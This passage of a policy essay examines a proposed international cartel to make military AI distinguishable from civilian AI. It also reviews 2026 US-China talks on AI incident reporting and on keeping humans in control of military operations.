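The cartel Vaynman and Volpe propose is more ambitious. It would require marks and separate hardware to distinguish military from civilian AI, and its members would use their power to enforce these requirements. They don't think one country could do this alone, since American export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. An agreement between two governments would leave out too many other countries and companies. The cartel would therefore include the leading states and firms, with stricter rules for outsiders.

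Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, give a reason to include companies, which is that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join out of self-interest, as they have in other industries:

- Timber companies can charge more for certified wood, and major retailers insist on it.
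- American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were excluded from markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- In the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from financing wars, governments provide customs checks that companies couldn't carry out themselves.

The comparison with timber is the weakest. Retailers ask for certified wood because their customers care about forests. The main buyers of military AI would be armed forces, which would also be the most tempted to ignore the rules.

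Vaynman and Volpe say openly that their proposal depends on several assumptions. They expect the leading powers to reach major milestones at about the same time, and breakthroughs to become public fairly quickly. They also consider the cartel possible only under three conditions:

- The first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most economically valuable work) does not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its rivals.
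- States gain no large or lasting advantage by making weapons that are now easy to recognize look civilian.
- The rules do not expose company secrets in ways that weaken the members or make them vulnerable.

The expectation that breakthroughs will become public has some support, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview even though it allowed only selected companies to use it. The condition about an overwhelming advantage is more doubtful, because the temptation to cheat depends on what governments believe. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible to keep its military advantage, and a government that agreed with them would not tie itself to a cartel. The condition about company secrets is also hard to reconcile with regular audits. Even METR's friendly review of Anthropic's research led the company to remove a lot from the published findings.

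The article in IPG-Journal predicts that developing countries left outside would resent another discriminatory system that widened the gap in AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, Vaynman and Volpe's main model, kept sensitive technology from India until 2008 and then gave India a disputed exemption. An AI cartel would probably face similar pressure to make exceptions for important partners.

The cartel therefore changes who is responsible for making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, but the need to tell them apart remains. Its members would still have to detect systems that lacked the required marks.

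### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far chosen dialogue. In September 2026, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump and Xi then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The American government said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

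On November 10, Bessent said the United States and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common methods could eventually give them an agreed standard, like the neutron readings that inspectors used for Soviet missiles. But sharing methods would not let either country test the other's models.

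Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on November 19. The separate exchange between their officials was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place.

After the summit, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. This rule restricts an act, and goes further than the two countries' 2024 statement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as ensuring that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep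 humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

War on the Rocks concluded before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue and the incident channel were not arms control, because they didn't restrain either country's AI development and had no means of verification or enforcement. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes a broader definition, which covers all military cooperation between potential enemies meant to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. An incident channel might meet this definition if the two armed forces used it. So far, however, the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier have led the talks, which officials have prepared as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

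The understanding on human control comes closest to arms control, because it would restrict a military use of AI. But it is unwritten, and its key terms are undefined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a violation, because an attack would look the same to them whether an officer had considered the machine's recommendation for an hour or approved it in a second.
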